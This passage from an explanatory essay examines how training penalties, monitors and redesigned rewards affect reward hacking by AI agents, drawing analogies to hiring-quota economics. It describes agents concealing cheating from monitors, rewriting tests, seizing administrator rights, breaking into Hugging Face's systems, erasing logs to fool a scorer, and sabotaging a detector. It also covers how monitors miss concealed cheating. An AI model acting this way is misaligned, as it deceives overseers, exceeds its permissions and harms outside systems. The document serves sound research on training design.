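Large gaps became much less common as the penalty rose, which counts against the idea that penalties usually just hide cheating. Hochberg also compared runs that differed only in the size of the penalty. When the penalty rose by one step, the share of solutions that passed all the tests increased by at least five percentage points in 61 of 176 comparisons and fell by at least that much in 18. So the models were doing more real work, at least in these cases.

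Training also held each model close to its original behavior, and the strength of this constraint separated good runs from bad ones more sharply than the penalty did. In all 60 runs with the strongest constraint, the gap was at most 8.5 points, with or without a penalty. Ordinary mistakes can also cause a gap, since code may fail a hidden test even if the model was trying to solve the problem.

The probe gave low deception scores to 119 of the 266 penalized runs in Hochberg's main analysis. In 75 of these 119, the gap was still above 10 points. This doesn't prove that the penalty caused any concealment, but a developer who accepted every run with a low score would have accepted many models whose code often failed the hidden tests.

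### Penalties that a program can check

Monitoring is easier when the monitor only needs to recognize a specific action. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) studies rules that forbid specific actions, such as deleting a database or calling a customer outside business hours. Li and Shi keep the reward for finishing the task and add a penalty for each violation. A fixed program detects violations from the action and the situation in which the agent took it.

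The test used TerminalBench, where an agent completes tasks by typing commands into a real computer system. Agents trained only to finish their tasks took an average of 3.71 harmful actions per task, compared with 0.66 for agents trained with the penalty. The penalized agents also took more productive actions, about 13 per task compared with four, so they had not become passive.

However, the agents rarely finished the tasks. They succeeded about 10 percent of the time with the penalty and 12 percent without it, rates too close to tell apart. The harmful commands can't have been earning these agents much reward, so G, the gain from the forbidden means, was probably small. A penalty should remove such violations much more easily than cheating that earns the full reward. In simpler simulations of system administration and customer service, where the agents usually succeeded, the penalty nearly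 eliminated violations without lowering the success rate. But Li and Shi chose rules that don't determine whether the agent succeeds, so these tests also provide little evidence about violations that earn a large reward.

A penalty can remove useful behavior along with the forbidden behavior. When Li and Shi trained a model to prove theorems, penalizing errors but not rewarding success, it stopped solving problems in all three runs. A model can avoid such a penalty by attempting nothing. Li and Shi therefore advise developers to keep rewarding success and to penalize particular actions, never a lack of progress. They also recommend a small reward for following the rule, so that the model learns what to do instead.

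Their last piece of advice is to make sure the model sometimes behaves correctly during training. In one simulation, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before it could write to a protected file. It never did this by itself, and no combination of rewards and penalties taught it to, because there was no correct behavior to reinforce. After a single demonstration, it learned to do the task perfectly.

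Li and Shi also replaced the fixed program with a judge, a copy of the same model that looked for violations. The judge caught every violation, and only about 6 percent of its flags were false. But agents trained with it never completed a task and committed an average of 0.94 violations per task, compared with 0.38 under the fixed program. Li and Shi blame the false flags, which fits the importance of false alarms in Hochberg's model. The experiment was small, with only three runs of each kind, and results under the fixed program varied widely. Jiang and colleagues' detector was also learned, and it worked well, so a developer can't assume that every learned monitor will fail. But that detector was trained on about 133,000 labeled attempts, far more evidence than most developers will have about a new kind of violation.

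Developers often don't know in advance what to forbid. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a system that looks for new kinds of reward hacking during training and adds penalties for them. The system improved the quality of answers in clinical counseling and creative writing. But it has to find a new kind of hacking before it can penalize it, so it can't prevent the first cases.

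### When to expect compliance and when concealment

The experiments conflict with Hochberg's model less than they first seem to. The penalties that worked best were large enough to make honest work the better choice, and they targeted violations that a program or a well-trained detector could recognize. Reliable detection brings d close to D, so an AI gains little from concealment. Most of the problems in these studies also had honest solutions that the AIs could often find, which corresponds to a low w. Hochberg's model predicts compliance under these conditions too.

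The theory predicts concealment when the agent thinks a task is probably unsolvable and the monitor often misses one way of cheating. None of these experiments measured how penalized models behave on tasks they believe to be unsolvable. Such tasks occur in practice, as in the ExploitGym incident of July 2026. A developer who relies on penalties therefore has good reason to remove broken tasks from training. She can also remove the reward for cheating or reward honest reports that a task is unsolvable.

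Developers can also keep some monitors' results out of the reward. Hochberg reports that OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a training run, because a penalty might teach the model to evade the monitors. The flagged behavior may then keep earning its reward, but developers can still use the monitors to find out what the model does.

Hochberg proposes comparing a monitor used in training with a second one kept out of it. In the earlier example, the agent concealed its cheating in 20 percent of runs, and the training monitor flagged 6 percent. If the second monitor catches 70 percent of concealed cheating, it will flag 14 percent. The 8-point difference is a sign that cheating continues, provided that the two monitors are equally good at catching open cheating and equally prone to false alarms. If they miss the same violations, their flag rates will be similar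 even though the cheating continues, so the second monitor should rely on different evidence from the first.

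## Does changing the objective work better?

A penalty is meant to outweigh the reward for cheating, but it leaves that reward in place. A developer can instead change what she rewards so that the agent gains less, or nothing, by cheating. For decades, economists have studied hiring quotas, which similarly change what an employer must do to make a profit.

### What a hiring quota does

Fang and Moro describe a 1960s federal plan for Philadelphia that required building contractors to say in advance how many minority workers they would hire. The plan aimed for Black workers to hold 30 percent of the jobs in each trade, to match their share of the area's workforce.

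Coate and Loury added a similar rule to their model. The employer still chooses the applicants who will earn her the most, but she must give the demanding job to the same share of each group. In the earlier example, she accepts applicants with unclear test results if they are from group A and rejects them if they are from group B, so two-thirds of group A trains but only half of group B does. She gives the job to 78 percent of group A and 25 percent of group B, and the quota forces her to close this gap.

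Suppose the groups are the same size. The employer loses 2 by hiring a worker from B who failed the test, because that worker is certainly untrained. She loses only 1/4 on average by turning away a worker from A with an unclear result. She therefore accepts all of B's workers with unclear results, which raises B's share to 67 percent, and rejects a quarter of A's, which lowers A's share to the same level. B's workers now have as much reason to train as A's used to, and two-thirds of them do. After some adjustment, the employer finds workers with unclear results worth accepting from both groups. The groups then stay equal even if the government drops the quota.

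Now suppose that group A makes up 95 percent of the workforce. To avoid hiring one more worker from B, the employer would have to turn away 19 from A, at a total cost of 4.75. Hiring the worker from B costs her only 2, even if he failed the test. She therefore hires everyone in B whose result was unclear and a third of those who failed, which raises B's hiring rate to 78 percent. But people in B can now often get the job without training, so only 44 percent of them train. To meet the quota, she has to hire more of those who fail, which reduces training again. The decline ends when she hires half of those who fail and only a third of group B trains.

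| Group B | Before the quota | Quota succeeds | Quota backfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share hired | 25% | 78% | 78% |
| Chance of getting the job with training | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of getting it without training | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Share that trains | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Employer's average profit per worker in the group | 0.25 | 0.44 | −0.56 |

Coate and Loury call the last outcome a patronizing equilibrium. The employer believes that fewer people in group B are skilled, and her low standard makes this true. If the government dropped the quota, she would go back to rejecting people in B with unclear results, and half of the group would train, as before.

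According to Fang and Moro, a quota always leaves employers with the same opinion of both groups if lowering the standard for a group always increases the share hired, even after workers adjust their training. The example doesn't meet this condition. An employer hires 78 percent of group B whether it accepts none of the workers who fail the test or half of them, because fewer workers train under the lower standard. Employers can therefore hire both groups at the same rate while holding them to different standards.

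Even when the quota backfires in this model, it does not harm the workers in group B, because the job pays a fixed wage and they get it more often. In Moro and Norman's model, where wages are competitive, a quota can hurt the workers it is meant to help. In their simple version of the labor market, the government could avoid unequal outcomes by also requiring equal average pay for both groups in each kind of job. Coate and Loury also studied employers who are prejudiced as well as uninformed. With such employers, raising the target gradually may work better than demanding equal shares at once.

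The quota backfires because the government wants equally skilled groups but only requires equal hiring, which costs the employer less to provide than equal skills. Whether a new objective helps depends on the easiest way to satisfy it.

### Four ways to change an AI system's objective

The coding agent from earlier earns 1 point when a program passes its tests. Honest work succeeds with probability h, and rewriting the tests succeeds with probability 0.9. The agent's developer could change this setup in four ways.

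- **Remove the reward for cheating.** She scores the program on tests that the agent can't reach, so rewriting the visible ones earns nothing.
- **Reward a protected result.** She adds points for something that cheating tends to damage, such as code that other programmers can maintain. The bonus for variety in Wu and colleagues' hiring game worked this way.
- **Pay for honest reports.** The agent earns something for correctly saying that a task can't be done.
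- **Improve the permitted means.** She provides better tools or clearer instructions, which raises h.

These changes have different effects on a task with no honest solution. The gain from the forbidden means, G, starts at 0.9. Better tools don't change it, because h stays at zero. If the agent can earn 0.6 by reporting the problem, G falls to 0.3. A bonus for maintainable code lowers G only if cheating forfeits the bonus, and an agent that rewrites the tests might still write tidy code. If the developer removes all reward for cheating, G is zero on every task, including the impossible ones.

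### Taking away the reward

Hochberg includes this remedy in his model of an agent that can work honestly, cheat openly or conceal its cheating. In the earlier example, cheating lowers the agent's payoff by 0.05, and concealing it lowers the payoff by another 0.1. The monitor catches 90 percent of open cheating and 30 percent of concealed cheating. The table compares the penalty with two kinds of repair that include no penalty.

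| Expected payoff | Penalty on detected cheating | Cheating never earns a reward | Only open cheating stops earning a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open cheating | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.55 | −0.15 | 0.85 |
| Honest work on a solvable task | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Giving up on an unsolvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When cheating never earns a reward, it only lowers the agent's payoff, and concealing it lowers the payoff by another 0.1. Giving up loses nothing, so it is better for the agent than cheating with or without concealment. This is true whatever the monitor's detection rates are, so the developer doesn't need to know how much cheating the monitor misses.

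The improvement may still be slow on unsolvable tasks. In Hochberg's equations, how fast a behavior disappears depends on how much worse it is than the alternative. Open cheating is only 0.05 worse than giving up, while concealed cheating is 0.15 worse. In the time open cheating takes to halve relative to giving up, concealed cheating falls to an eighth. If the cost of cheating were zero, open cheating would have the same payoff as giving up, and training would not reduce it relative to giving up.

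The main danger is that an incomplete repair can be worse than a penalty, as the last column of the table shows. Hochberg warns that developers repair the flaws their monitors reveal, so repairs may favor cheating that the monitors can't detect. Suppose the developer locks the test files after her monitor catches the agent rewriting them, but the agent can also cheat in a way the monitor seldom detects. Without a penalty, this concealed cheating earns 0.85, which is more than honest work earns on any task. With the penalty, honest work was at least the better choice on tasks the agent knew it could solve.

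A developer could combine the two measures. Suppose her repairs stop four out of five cheating attempts, open or concealed, from earning anything. Concealed cheating would still earn 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05 on average, which is more than giving up earns. If she also withholds the reward from the cheating she detects, concealed cheating earns 0.2 × 0.7 − 0.15 = −0.01 on average, so the two measures together deter it even though neither would alone.

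Hochberg recommends that developers search training tasks for flaws even when no monitor has flagged them, and score solutions on tests the model has never seen. Unlike repairs to individual flaws, hidden tests can make several ways of cheating useless at once, including some the developer hasn't thought of. But hidden tests don't stop an agent that finds them, as OpenAI's agent found the hidden software library.

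### Paying for honest reports

A developer who tries to remove impossible tasks from training will miss some. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a simulated social media site. The site had no way to set the time. The agent explored the system and found that its browser was running with administrator rights. It then took full control of the machine, changed the time and received the reward. OpenAI tries to fix such tasks but says that the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every problem has a legitimate solution.

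An honest agent would have reported that the site could not do what the instructions asked. In Hochberg's model, the developer can pay an amount r for such a report. To discourage false reports, she checks a share σ of them and pays nothing for any she finds to be false. If the agent believes that the task is unsolvable with probability w, it expects to earn

payoff of a report = r × [1 − σ × (1 − w)]

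because it loses the payment only if the task is solvable and the developer checks.

If the agent knows that the task is unsolvable, w is 1 and the report earns r. The developer also penalizes detected cheating, so concealed cheating earns 0.55, and the agent reports instead when r is higher. In Hochberg's example, where the monitor misses more concealed cheating, r has to be above 0.87, nearly as much as the reward for solving a task. Using three monitors with independent errors lowers this threshold to 0.70, because they reduce what concealed cheating earns.

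The checks matter because the agent could also collect r by calling a solvable task impossible. If r is 0.8 and nobody checks, a false report earns 0.8, while honest work earns 0.7. The developer has to check more than one report in eight to make honest work the better choice. If the effort of honest work reduced the agent's payoff by 0.4 instead of 0.3, she would have to check more than one in four. The more effort honest work takes, the more tempting cheating becomes and the more often she has to check.

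Choosing σ is harder when the agent isn't sure whether a task is solvable. The next table shows what the agent does at different values of w, with r fixed at 0.8.

| Share of reports checked | Works honestly | Conceals its cheating | Reports the task as unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | w below 7% | never | w above 7% |
| 40% | w below 21% | almost never | w above 22% |
| 60% | w below 21% | w from 21% to 48% | w above 48% |

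With few checks, the agent gives up on tasks it thinks it could very probably solve. With many checks, an unsure agent risks getting nothing for an honest mistake, so it prefers to cheat. Checking 40 percent of reports nearly eliminates concealed cheating, although the agent still reports tasks that are 75 percent likely to be solvable. Developers would struggle to find this checking rate in practice because it depends on how much concealed cheating the monitor misses.

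The timing of the reward for reports may matter as much as its size. Hochberg simulated a small neural network that used the same weights for solvable and unsolvable tasks. When he introduced the penalty and the reward together, 50 of 100 runs still had concealed cheating on the unsolvable tasks after 8,000 training updates. So did all 50 runs in a separate set that used Adam, a common training algorithm. When he rewarded reports from the start of training and added the penalty later, 98 of 100 runs ended with honest reports.

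Hochberg suggests that training on solvable tasks, where reports were false, taught the network not to report, and that this carried over to unsolvable tasks. Meanwhile, concealed cheating spread, and reports became too rare for training to reinforce them. When he used separate networks for the two kinds of task, only 4 of 100 runs ended in concealed cheating. His networks had just eight hidden units, so the exact proportions are weak evidence about language models, but the problem could arise in any model that learns from both kinds of task.

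### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

OpenAI has adopted a version of the report payment. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, it concluded that one cause was that the agents had no safe way out of tasks that seemed impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company is making wider use of graders (programs or models that score an agent's work) that judge how the agent completed a task as well as whether it did. An agent can now earn reward by recognizing that a task is broken, asking what the instructions mean, or stopping before it does anything unsafe. OpenAI also says it is using reward models in more of its training to discourage unsafe behavior. It doesn't give the size of the rewards or the share of reports it checks, so readers can't compare them with Hochberg's thresholds.

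OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives test results for a model released in September. In one test, agents attempted the hardest ExploitGym tasks, and OpenAI planted a second copy of each answer in nearby computer systems that the agents had no permission to attack. The table compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models used their maximum reasoning effort in the first three tests.

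| Behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the systems holding the planted answers | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Retried or bypassed an action that a safety reviewer had blocked | 5% | 0% |
| Received a flag for serious misconduct in simulated everyday coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI's launch announcement gives a lower figure for Sol in the first test, 48 percent, but the same zero for Astra. Another test comes closer to measuring what a report payment should improve. The models received a task that required an unavailable search tool. Sol's final answers failed to disclose that the tool was unavailable about ten times as often as Astra's.

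Greater skill at honest work can't explain Astra's result with the planted answers. Astra solved only 1.3 percent of those tasks legitimately, so it still had a lot to gain by cheating. Something else must have changed, such as what it had learned to expect from cheating or its reluctance to cheat. OpenAI says Astra's training penalized cheating on other tasks but did not include planted answers of this kind.

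The results don't show how much the new graders contributed, because OpenAI changed several things between the two models, including the data it used early in training, and did not report results for a version of Astra without the grader changes. The improvement was largest in tests of specific restrictions and smaller in simulated everyday work, where serious misconduct fell by about half.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found more problems when it gave Astra difficult simulated hacking tasks on which earlier attempts had failed. When the instructions did not say whether Astra could use the internet, it attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, it did so in 2 of 500. So a clear rule still made a large difference after the changes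 in training. Astra often considered that the situation might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this affected Astra's behavior.

### Lifting the ban and leaving the reward

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it earns rewards by cheating. The researchers took a model that had not been trained as an assistant and taught it about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through specially written documents or in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks that Anthropic uses to train Claude. The model learned to cheat, as they had expected.

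The model also began to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with people who had harmful goals. Hochberg reports that when the researchers asked it to write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the program in 12 percent of trials. Standard safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

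Three measures helped. The first was to stop the model from learning to cheat. For example, penalizing the model when a classifier flagged cheating prevented both the cheating and the other misconduct, though Hochberg notes that this cheating was blatant and easy to detect. The second was to make the safety training more varied. The third was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but it misbehaved much less elsewhere.

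Unlike the four redesigns above, giving permission lifts the prohibition and leaves the reward in place, so G is as large as before. Because the shortcut is no longer forbidden, the model can earn the reward without learning to break rules. In the inequality G > pF + n, permission seems to preserve n, the model's own reluctance to break other rules. This supports the earlier concern that rewarding one kind of violation can weaken a model's reluctance to commit others.

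Permitting the shortcut doesn't give the developer a working program, however. Similarly, legalizing statistical discrimination would reduce the number of employers breaking the law, but employers would turn away as many women as before. A developer might reasonably use permission as insurance against flaws in training that she hasn't found. If she knows about a flaw, removing the reward for the shortcut is better, because training then doesn't reinforce it.

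### Can an agent game the new objective too?

Wang and Huang argue that every evaluation omits something, including a redesigned objective. An agent that can't rewrite its tests may still neglect any quality that the tests don't measure. But a developer can remove the benefit of one particular violation even with an incomplete evaluation. If she scores the program on tests that the agent can't reach or predict, rewriting the visible ones doesn't raise the score, whatever else the score leaves out. Omissions matter more when she adds a reward for a protected result, because she has to measure that result, and the agent may find an easy way to raise the measurement. The employer in the patronizing equilibrium satisfies her quota in this way.

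The July incident shows how agents might respond to graders that check methods. Most of the agents had already worked out the right answer to their ExploitGym task from the benchmark's public code. But the published benchmark also checked whether an agent had used the intended security flaw, and the agents believed that their own scorer did the same. OpenAI found that many of them kept attacking Hugging Face for this reason, even though they had obtained the answer days before. Some tried to erase or alter records of their actions to hide the cheating from the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so these efforts did not help them.

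These agents were responding to a grader they only imagined, but a real grader that rewards legitimate methods would give them the same incentive, because it would also reward convincing imitations. OpenAI found no case of the tampering affecting the logs its graders and monitors use. This suggests that developers should grade an agent's methods using records the agent can't edit, never its own account of its work.

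### Is profit the right standard?

An employer may object that a fairer objective will cost her money. Computer scientists have proposed many definitions of a fair algorithm, and several seem to conflict with profit and with one another. In *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, Kasy (2024) argues that these conflicts are less fundamental than they look, because most of the definitions measure how far an employer is from maximizing her profit.

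Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, and 60 people in one group and 40 in the other would earn the employer more than their wages. If she could see everyone's productivity, she would hire exactly those 100 people. She would make no mistakes in either group, so her error rates would be equal, as common definitions of fairness require. Kasy proves that the difference between the groups' error rates can't exceed a fixed multiple of the profit the employer loses through her mistakes. As her mistakes disappear, the definitions stop conflicting with profit and with one another.

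But the employer has still hired 60 people from one group and 40 from the other. If the difference in productivity comes from worse schools or past discrimination, her decisions pass that disadvantage on, even though they count as fair. Kasy concludes that the remaining conflict is between profit and people's welfare, and that definitions of this kind favor the owners of firms over disadvantaged groups. He imagines a company whose program does not promote two Black employees because it predicts that one will have children and the other will care for elderly relatives. An economist testifies that the program isn't biased because it maximizes profit, as the company intended.

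Kasy's argument also applies to statistical discrimination. If a group label helps predict productivity, a profit-maximizing employer will use it, and by these definitions that is fair. This reasoning is not a defense under Title VII, as *Manhart* showed, so we can't judge whether an employer complies with the law by whether she maximized profit.

In practice, however, the conflict with profit remains, because no employer can see everyone's productivity. With the noisy test from earlier, for example, obeying the law costs the employer 2 when she considers Ana and Ben.

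Kasy proposes judging an algorithm by how it affects people's welfare. A researcher would estimate how each decision changes people's lives, then add up the changes, usually giving more weight to those who are worse off. This standard can require more than equal hiring, because if one group starts with less income or education, hiring equal shares of both groups leaves that gap unchanged. Kasy acknowledges that somebody has to decide whose welfare counts and how to measure it, and he allows for a standard that also gives some weight to profit.

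Sometimes an organization only needs to notice that it has chosen the wrong target. Kasy discusses an algorithm that healthcare providers used to find the patients at greatest risk. It gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients because it predicted the cost of their care instead of their health. The providers wanted to help the sickest patients, so an algorithm that predicted health would have served the providers better too.

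The company in Kasy's promotion example has no such reason to change, since its program already does what the company wants. A government that wanted a different result would have to make that result profitable, for instance by subsidizing the promotion of people who care for relatives. As with a quota, it would then need to predict the cheapest way for companies to collect the money.
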